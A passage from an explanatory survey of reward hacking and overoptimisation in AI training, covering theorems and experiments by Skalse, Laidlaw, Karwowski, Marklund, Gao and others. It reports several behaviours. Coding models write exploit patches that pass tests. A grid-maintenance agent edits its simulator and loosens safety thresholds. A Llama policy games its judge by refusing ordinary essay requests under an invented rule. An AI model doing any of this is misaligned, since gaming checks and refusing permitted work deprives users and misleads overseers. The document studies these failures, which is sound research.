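| Writes readable, working patches 90% of the time and broken ones otherwise | 90% | 2.7 |

The first model has the higher score, but the second is much better. The proxy and the intended goal are therefore a hackable pair, even though the tests are right about every patch they run.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies contains an open set, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones and those that order the policies exactly as V does. Containing an open set roughly means that training can adjust some policy's action probabilities slightly in any direction.

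This is because average reward is linear. A policy's average reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of how often the policy takes the action in that situation multiplied by the reward for it. If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, U and V are both linear functions of the coordinates. Let **u** and **v** be the vectors along which U and V rise fastest. If **u** and **v** point in different directions, a small step along **u**/|**u**| − **v**/|**v**| raises U and lowers V. When the policies fill a region of the plot, the region always contains two policies that differ by such a step.

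Narrowing the set of policies in the obvious ways does not help, because the narrower sets still fill a region and the theorem covers them. One such set leaves out low-scoring policies, which a good algorithm won't end up with, and keeps those within any fixed margin of the best score. Another leaves out very random policies and keeps those that take some action with at least 99% probability in every situation.

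When the set of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues show that for any V, some non-constant score is unhackable without ordering the policies as V does, provided at least two of the policies behave differently. Their proof starts with a score equal to V and gradually changes it towards a reward that would reverse the order of two policies. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so at the first tie the score treats as equal some policies that V ranks differently, but it has not yet reversed any pair. There may be few such scores. In a small example with four deterministic policies, any reward that tied three of them was constant. A company that picks one of five finished models is choosing from a finite set, but training by gradient descent moves through a continuous one.

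Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the claim about hackability but not the claim about safety, and elsewhere they note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem shows that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, but not how much true reward would be lost or whether training would ever move from one policy to the other. If readable patches were worth 1.001 instead of 3, the tests would still be hackable, yet choosing the model with the higher pass rate could never lose more than 0.001. The definition also counts reversals that hardly matter, such as one involving a policy that scores poorly on dishwashing but happens to solve climate change, because training on dishwashing would never find that policy.

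### What a measured correlation guarantees

People choose a proxy because it seems to track what they want on familiar behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalise this by defining a *correlated proxy* as a score that correlates positively with V under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the score makes average V lower than the reference policy's. They then prove a lower bound on V that depends on the correlation and on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

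A simple version takes only a few lines. Put U and V on scales where each averages 0 and has variance 1 under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation there. Write V = ρU + W. Under the reference policy, the remainder W averages zero, is uncorrelated with U, and has variance 1 − ρ². Under an optimised policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[W].$$

The first term is the gain in score multiplied by ρ. Nobody observes the second, but there is a limit to how bad it can be, because π only reweights outputs that the reference policy could already produce. Since W averages zero under the reference policy,

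$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[W] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - 1\right) W\right].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of an average product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. For W this is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. For the other factor it is the square root of the *chi-squared divergence*, $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1)^2]$, which like KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. Therefore

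$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] \;\ge\; \rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues publish a slightly different limit, $\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}\right)$, which we get by splitting U into ρV plus a remainder instead. Both limits are valid, but theirs guarantees the larger gain whenever either guarantees any.

For best-of-n, the density $nu^{n-1}$ gives $\chi^2 = (n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* shows that this formula, like the corresponding one for KL, is in general an upper bound, so it is safe to use here. For normally distributed scores with a favourable correlation of 0.9, the limits are as follows, in standard deviations of U or V.

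| n | Gain in score | √χ² | Guaranteed gain in V, simple form | Guaranteed gain in V, published form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | none (−0.80) | none (−0.61) |

The guarantee ends because √χ² grows roughly as √(n/2), while the top score grows only as √(log n). A better grader delays this but doesn't prevent it. With a correlation of 0.99, both guarantees end shortly after n = 1,000.

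The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that optimising the proxy does harm. The limit has to hold for every joint distribution of U and V with the given correlation, and the effect of optimisation varies widely among them. If U and V are jointly normal with ρ = 0.9, best-of-100 raises V by 2.26 standard deviations, and more sampling keeps helping. Suppose instead that U is normal and V equals U, except that the highest-scoring 1% of outputs are bad, with values about 1.8 standard deviations below average. The correlation is again 0.90. Best-of-10 raises V by 1.18, but best-of-100 picks one of the bad outputs 63% of the time and lowers V by 0.32. A developer who knows only the correlation can't tell which case applies.

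She may not know the correlation either, because a random sample can miss rare bad outputs. In the second case, a sample without them would show a perfect correlation, and the formula would then guarantee that V rises as much as the score at any n. So the theorem replaces the problem of predicting what optimisation will do with the problem of measuring ρ well enough.

The limit is sometimes close to the true value. With the pass-or-fail grader, exploits rose from 0.3% of all patches to 40%, while correct patches rose from 30% to 40%. Before training, passing and being correct had a correlation of 0.993, and the change in proportions has a chi-squared divergence of about 53. The simple form guarantees that the share of correct patches rises by at least 9.6 points, and the published form gives almost exactly the true figure of 10. The developer could have correctly concluded from the theorem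 that the average would rise, but she would have had no warning that half of her passing patches were exploits. By the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, this training involved no reward hacking, since average V went up.

The order-2 Rényi divergence that Zhang and colleagues used equals log(1 + χ²), so chi-squared divergence is also sensitive to rare, very large probability ratios. KL divergence gives these ratios little weight, which is why chi-squared divergence can support a limit that KL can't.

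### Penalising divergence in practice

The published limit suggests training to maximise the score minus a multiple of √χ². The right multiple is the standard deviation of the score times $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so the penalty is weaker for a more accurate proxy. If the limit is above zero after training, and ρ is correct, V must have improved.

For a model that writes one answer to one prompt, the divergence is between two distributions of answers. For an agent that acts over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, usually giving later steps less weight. In their example, a simulated insulin pump's score includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step chooses nearly the same doses as the reference policy, so a penalty on differences between doses stays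 small. But the shortfall accumulates until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures reflects this change, because the policy now spends its time in states the reference policy rarely reached. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can support a general guarantee.

The penalties were tested on four fairly realistic tasks. In the traffic simulation, the true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the score is average speed, which correlates with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. A policy trained on speed alone blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

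| | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

For glucose, whether the penalty applied to actions or to occupancy determined whether training helped at all. The choice between χ² and KL mattered less. For the chatbot, where penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, the χ² and KL results are too close to separate. On the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states did about as well as the best χ² penalty. All these figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which the experimenters could pick only because they had the true reward. The chatbot's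 "true reward" was itself a larger reward model, and the experimenters did not include training directly on it because enough optimisation could hack it too.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

A correlation bound limits the damage but does not explain how it happens. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. It again treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are action frequencies. The points form a solid with flat faces, since no frequency can be negative, and the proxy and true rewards are both linear functions of position in that solid.

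Suppose each patch a coding model writes for a bug is correct, an exploit or a failure. Correct patches have value 1 and the others 0. The grader gives correct patches 1, failures 0 and exploits 1.2, perhaps because it adds a bonus for short patches and exploits tend to be short. Each policy is then a point in a triangle whose corners are the models that write only one kind of patch. The path of steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the average score fastest, has two straight parts.

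| | Correct | Exploiting | Failing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 0.3% | 69.7% | 0.30 |
| Edge of the triangle | 55% | 45% | 0% | 1.09 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |

On the first part of the path, for every 11 points that failing patches lose, correct ones gain 4 and exploits gain 7. Both kinds score better than a failure, so score and value rise together. At the edge, no failing patches are left to replace, and the score can rise only by trading correct patches for exploits. The reward functions are unchanged, but the constraint has turned the path in a direction that lowers V.

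In general, V rises at first if the angle between the two slopes is less than 90°. The path turns again each time it meets another face of the solid, and each turn may start a decline. Karwowski and colleagues also show that the path's gain in score per unit of distance never increases. Later stretches run closer to right angles to the direction of the score, so a decline becomes more likely the longer optimisation continues. But V may never fall if the angle between the slopes is small or the faces lie favourably.

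The peak V reaches before falling depends on the optimiser. If the developer trains the same model with a KL penalty and slowly weakens the penalty, the share of correct patches peaks at 96%, because exploits are much rarer at the start and take longer to catch up. The policy still ends up writing only exploits.

The geometry yields a rule for when to stop. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the two slopes is at most θ. If the path makes an angle φ with the direction of the score, the angle between the path and the direction of V could be as large as φ + θ. Once that exceeds 90°, moving on could lower V. The gain in score per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, and φ + θ exceeds 90° exactly when cos φ < sin θ. So she should stop as soon as

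$$\frac{\text{gain in score}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times (\text{steepness of the score}).$$

In the triangle, the angle is 69°, so the threshold is 0.93 of the maximum gain per unit of distance. The first part of the path gains at the maximum rate and the second at 0.16 of it, so the rule stops at the edge. It would stop there for any assumed bound above 9°, but with a bound of 5°, training would continue until every patch was an exploit. When the bound is correct and the gain per unit of distance keeps falling, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst case over all intended rewards within the bound.

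Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds (grids, trees and randomly generated environments) with random rewards and proxies at various angles from them. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of environment. The rule stops as soon as any reward within the given angle of the proxy might fall, and in most runs the true reward would have kept rising. The 19.3% figure comes from random rewards, so it can't be carried over to rewards that people design or learn from data.

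A developer would also need a way to bound θ. The correlation she measures under the reference policy can be a poor estimate of the cosine of the angle. In the triangle, the cosine is the correlation between score and value when the three kinds of patch are equally common, which is 0.36. Under the reference policy, where exploits are only 0.3% of patches, the correlation is 0.99. If she used 0.99 as the cosine, she would assume an angle of about 8° and keep training until the policy reached the exploits. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments of the true reward or from how the proxy was learned. If she used expert judgments, she would have to make sure the experts saw plenty of behaviour that the reference policy rarely produces.

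### How much information a safe proxy needs

All these results take the proxy's quality as given. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) works out how much a designer would have to put into a proxy for it to survive optimisation by an extremely capable agent. In the paper's model, the designer values outcomes, such as everything that happens on a power grid, regardless of the actions that led to them. She supplies the proxy before the agent has learned how the world works. The agent then learns its environment completely and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

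They define catastrophe using two reference points. The *contemporary value* is the best value a policy can achieve when it is chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For instance, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the value that results when a fully capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. They expect this to be far worse, because such an agent would rearrange the world to pursue an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic when it falls below a chosen safety threshold between the two values.

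The theorem bounds the mutual information I(V; U), which measures how much knowing the proxy reveals about the intended reward. If the designer constructs the proxy from a fixed-length data set, the data set must contain at least this many bits. For the proxy to be safe,

$$I(V;U) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[s\log_2\frac{s}{q} + (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-q}\right].$$

The safety threshold is s, and q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, though the added half standard deviation is unnecessary in the simplest case. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between the distributions of two coin tosses. The largest *attainability* of any outcome is p. An outcome's attainability is the probability, over the environments the agent might face, that an agent trying to bring it about would succeed.

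Marklund and colleagues first prove a toy version. Each outcome is independently safe (value 1) with probability q and otherwise unsafe (value 0). Each outcome also gets a random label from 1 to L, where L = 1/p, and one label is then drawn. Only outcomes with that label are attainable, and the agent picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward.

The designer doesn't know the label when she supplies the proxy, so she needs a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group. An uninformed proxy puts a safe outcome at the top of any given group with probability q. To raise that probability to s, the proxy must carry at least as many bits about the group as the expression in brackets, which is the minimum needed to turn a coin with bias q into one with bias s. The groups share no outcomes and safety is independent across outcomes, so information about one group doesn't help with another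 and the requirements add up. The success rate may vary between groups, but because the expression is convex, the total is still at least L times the requirement for the average rate.

Let one outcome in a hundred be safe and set the threshold at 0.9. The expression in brackets is then 5.5 bits.

| Attainability of each outcome | Groups | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 5.5 bits |
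| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 690 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 0.69 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000,000,000 | 0.69 gigabytes |

The factor 1/p accounts for most of the product. It is roughly the number of safe outcomes a contingency plan must list for at least one to probably be attainable. The other factor grows slowly, and would rise from 5.5 bits to only about 35 if one outcome in a trillion were safe.

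Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages few and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that its code still passes, which puts the grid at risk of a serious blackout. The designer could patch the reward against this once she had thought of it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need descriptions of millions or billions of outcomes, more than any designer could supply.

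This estimate seems too high. The theorem requires only enough bits to find *a* safe outcome, and if there are many safe outcomes, that is fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full. For the expression in brackets to reach a terabyte, the safe fraction would have to be smaller than one in 2 to the power of several trillion. With less extreme numbers, the information needed is large but not obviously out of reach. For example, the megabyte-scale requirement in the table is about as much information as the text of one novel.

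### Are outcomes really independent?

Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on p, and p depends on treating outcomes as unrelated. In the basic theorem, the value of each outcome is an independent draw. A designer who learns that one day of normal grid operation was acceptable learns nothing about another day that differs only in one log timestamp, and has to supply information about each separately. Nobody builds rewards this way. Designers who fit a reward model to comparisons, for example, do so because it generalises to answers nobody has compared.

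Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and respond with a second theorem. They divide the outcomes into cells, with the same value for every outcome in a cell and independent values for different cells. The agent knows the division and can generalise perfectly within a cell. The same formula holds, except that p is now the attainability of a cell, meaning the probability that the agent can bring about some outcome in it. They argue that this needn't be larger than the attainability of a single outcome. If the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances, the agent can bring about either every outcome in a cell or none of them, so the two probabilities are equal.

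The reply depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose a cell contains ten million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If either all of them are attainable or none are, p stays at one in a million and the designer still needs 5.5 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the chance that at least one is attainable is over 99.99%, and she needs about 5.5 bits. The grid looks more like the second case, because an agent can nearly always produce some day without a blackout, even though it can hardly ever produce one exact day of logs. For this reason, cells that group outcomes by what people care about would often have high attainability.

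The second theorem assumes that the agent is given the cells, which group outcomes that people regard as equivalent. This is already a good deal of knowledge about what people want, and a proxy that draws the boundaries wrongly could fail even with high attainability. Both theorems also assume that the intended reward is independent of which distributions of outcomes the agent can attain. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work. They describe their results as applying to any objective that today's industrial methods produce. The results don't depend on how the designer builds the proxy, but they do depend on how values and attainable outcomes are distributed in the world, and nobody has measured either for real tasks.

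One general point from the proof holds despite these objections. A proxy has to be accurate for everything the agent can do, and a more capable agent can do more things that the designer never considered. If those things are largely unrelated, the information the designer needs grows in proportion to their number.

### A limited amount of optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and maximises λ times the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from that starting point, rather than maximising the proxy alone. Here λ is the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy that can be specified in that many bits, and a λ above zero, for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The result requires only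 that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out to be better than others.

The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the intended reward plus independent normal noise. Shrinking the multiple makes the proxy's information about the intended reward as small as needed. At λ = 0, average value rises at a rate equal to the multiple times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough positive λ must raise average value.

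For any fixed proxy U and intended goal V, reweighting a reference policy's outputs in proportion to $e^{\lambda U}$ changes average V at an initial rate equal to the covariance of U and V under that policy. The first small step therefore helps if U and V are positively correlated on familiar outputs, even if U is badly wrong about rare ones.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find a good λ or guarantee a worthwhile gain. In the triangle example, the share of correct patches starts at 30% and at first rises by about 2 percentage points for each 0.1 added to λ. It peaks at 96% when λ is about 6 and falls below 30% once λ passes 27. The average score keeps rising throughout, so the developer can't use it to tell where the share peaks or where it drops below 30%.

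## Experiments that push reward models, judges and tests past their range

The score doesn't show where the intended value peaks, so experimenters have to measure that value throughout training, on the policy's current outputs. This is expensive with human judges because the differences are small, so each point on the curve needs many judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model, which labelled pairs of answers and whose score they defined as V. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels, as an ordinary reward model is trained on people's choices. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded both scores throughout.

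### Two curves with a peak

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and learned from up to 90,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They optimised each proxy by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

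Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The average gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate values of α and β for each method. In the best-of-n formula, α is the gold score gained per unit of d at the very start, and β determines how quickly that rate declines. In the formula for reinforcement learning, α is the gold score at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero. That formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

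The slopes of the two curves are α − 2βd and α − β − β log d. Setting each slope to zero gives that curve's peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score back to zero at | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

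(A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is where the maximum occurs.)

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gains peak at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. They would disappear at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples, so best-of-n can hardly reach that point. Reinforcement learning can reach it because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. In these experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps.

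Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 samples per prompt, about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the result well when they ran up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they already had. They didn't test the reinforcement learning formula this way, because they picked it after comparing several candidates on the full curves.

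Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores. With reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, but β fell steadily as the proxy grew. Because the distance to the peak grows exponentially with α/β, a small change in β can move the peak a lot. For example, if α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gold score there from 1.8 to 3.1.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave no higher a gold score than one pass, while one pass over 8,000 gave a substantially higher score.

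Increasing the policy's size and adding a KL penalty also had less effect than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. The penalty result is compatible with the benefits that Laidlaw and colleagues measured, because a run that settles near the peak ends with a higher gold score than one that goes far past it.

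They interpret the two coefficients through the Goodhart taxonomy. The proxy's own score rose roughly in proportion to d. With ordinary noise, the gold score would also rise in a straight line, but less steeply, so they attribute the difference in slope to the regressional mechanism. They attribute the downward bend, β, mostly to extremal failure, where the proxy has to score answers unlike any in its training data. The curves alone don't establish this, since rare large errors could also bend them.

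### What a gold model leaves out

The experiment makes V easy to measure by treating the gold model's score as V. It can therefore capture errors that arise when a proxy imitates the gold model, but not errors in the gold model itself or in the human choices used to train it.

Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Between 100 and 1,000 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was about a tornado, and its gold score was −0.34. At 30,000 samples it was a pothole, described as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model gave this answer 0.55, so it counts as an improvement over the sponge on the gold curve.

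Errors of this kind also occur in reward models trained on real preferences. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write marking criteria that reproduce a reward model's choices (*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*). For a reward model based on ordinary users' preferences, the criteria ranked concrete, usable content above accuracy and favoured a confident tone that accepts the user's premise. A reward model for web pages preferred a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons were broken. These descriptions are approximate, since the criteria for the ordinary-user model matched its choices only about 76% of the time. But they identify a second gap, between what people choose and what developers want, that a synthetic gold standard doesn't include. If optimisation widens that gap too, true quality will peak before the gold score does.

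### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If a proxy fails on outputs unlike its training data, developers can collect labels on the new outputs and retrain it. Gao and colleagues derived a prediction for this from their formula. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each starting from the last policy with a fresh proxy, and that α and β never change. The total gold score is then k times the gain from one round of length d/k, or

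$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The peak is therefore k times as far away and k times as high. This can't continue indefinitely, because the formula breaks down for very short rounds. The assumption of constant coefficients also needs testing.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million, and a policy of 410 million. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and they trained a new proxy on the labels. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL when each round's policy restarted from the original model. Most methods gained little after the third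 round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained with every design.

The most reliable method was to train each proxy on the labels from all rounds so far. Part of its advantage must come from having more data, because by the fourth round it had four times as much as a proxy trained on the latest labels alone. Averaging the proxies from different rounds did no better than using the newest one, except that some combinations became competitive with larger proxies.

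The starting policy for each round mattered as much as the labels. Restarting from the original model worked best, although it discarded the previous round's training. Continuing from the last policy worked worst. The continued policy over-optimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Gao and colleagues' prediction also assumes that each round continues from the last policy, but the predicted benefit comes from dividing the distance into short rounds. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, so the policy they continued from was already damaged, and a better proxy in later rounds did not repair it.

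Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to renew the proxy before that happened. In one task, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert, giving written feedback and a score out of 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert. In both tasks, the proxy was the same model as the policy, prompted or further trained to grade.

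Training directly on the expert's marks raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, but used on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. Ye and Benton compared this with methods that needed fewer judgements. Training against a proxy that was never updated recovered 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans before the expert's marks began to fall. Adding the expert's advice to the proxy's prompt recovered about 35% for both, which for plans was no better than leaving the proxy unchanged.

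Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's written judgements did much better. For stories, 3,000 judgements at the start and 1,500 more every 500 training steps recovered around 80% of the gain, and a larger budget recovered all of it. For plans, fine-tuning recovered the full gain with a tenth of the judgements. The written reasoning was essential, since a proxy trained on as much data as the largest budget, but only on the marks, began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs with the same data but different random seeds varied considerably.

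### A gold judge that fails too

These recovery figures all depend on the expert model's scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* how such a measure can fail. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, some by giving a score immediately and others by writing out their reasoning first. They then used these smaller judges to train three policies, including Llama-3.1-8B.

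In the table, agreement measures how closely a judge's scores matched the gold judge's on a fixed test set, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
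| 4B, reasoning, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |

Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell sharply, and using larger judges only delayed the drop. Policies trained with judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning got nearly full marks from both their own judge and the gold judge.

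Liu and colleagues then read the best Llama policy's outputs. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. It used this strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected. When they rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target the pattern, the judge still gave high scores.

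The strategy also worked with a different grader and task format. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares two models' answers, this policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, placing it above DeepSeek-R1 and just below o3. The policies that started from Qwen models didn't reach the same level there. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, came close to o3 on the hard-prompt part as well. Its outputs added requirements that the user hadn't made and that its own answer happened to meet, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

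The reasoning judges trained the policy very well if V is whatever the gold judge approves of, but the outputs were worthless to someone who wanted an essay. This is probably because the small judges learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Comparing the two scores can reveal only errors that the judges don't share, and optimisation pushed the policy towards the shared ones. Ye and Benton's most successful proxies also learned from the expert's written judgements, and the expert's marks then measured their success. This doesn't show that their policies exploited the expert's errors, but a high recovery figure can't rule it out.

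### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy badly

In the table, the 14B judge with criteria agreed most with the gold judge, but policies trained on it did badly by the gold judge's standard, while policies trained on a 4B judge with lower agreement did well. Developers commonly compare reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs in a fixed test set that they rank correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* why accuracy leaves out information that matters for training.

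Accuracy depends only on order, but reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the differences. In the simplest case, where each output has its own adjustable weight, a training step changes that weight in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

the output's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. If all the likely outputs have almost the same reward, the policy hardly changes.

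Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three patches, with true values 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which is the correct order. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, which reverses the two better patches. By the formula, training on the second model raises the policy's average true value 45 times as fast at first. But that training ends with the policy writing only the middle patch, whose value of 0.5 equals the starting average, so all the early progress is lost. Training on the first model leads to the best patch if it continues long enough.

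Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance across the starting policy's outputs. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. Since variance depends on the policy, the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another very slowly. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

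They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, with a larger reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and answers from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward, which kept the correct order but left little variance. The table shows the two extreme mixtures, the compressed reward and the true reward.

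| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned only from UltraFeedback | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised true reward more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, one proxy raised true reward more than training on the true reward itself, but with longer training the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them built as a counterexample, so the negative correlation with accuracy is not a reason to prefer inaccurate models.

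The first two rows show another weakness of a fixed test set. A developer who used UltraFeedback to choose between these two reward models would pick the second, which is much less accurate on the policy's own outputs. Across their experiments, Razin and colleagues found that reward models like the second worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Even a test on the policy's current outputs becomes out of date as training changes those outputs.

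### Tests that reject good code and tests that pass bad code

A test suite also has a fixed range, and its two kinds of error have different consequences. Suppose 60% of a model's patches are correct.

| Fault in the tests | Pass rate | Passing patches that are correct | Failing patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject 25% of correct patches | 45% | 100% | 27% |
| Pass 25% of bad patches | 70% | 86% | 0% |
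| Reject 25% of correct patches and pass 37.5% of bad ones | 60% | 75% | 37.5% |

If the tests wrongly reject some good patches but never pass bad ones, the pass rate understates how often the model is right, but every pass can be trusted. If their only errors are passing bad patches, the pass rate is too high and only failures can be trusted. In the last row, the two kinds of error cancel, so the pass rate is correct even though a quarter of the passing patches are bad. Tests can therefore give an accurate benchmark score and still be unsafe for filtering individual patches.

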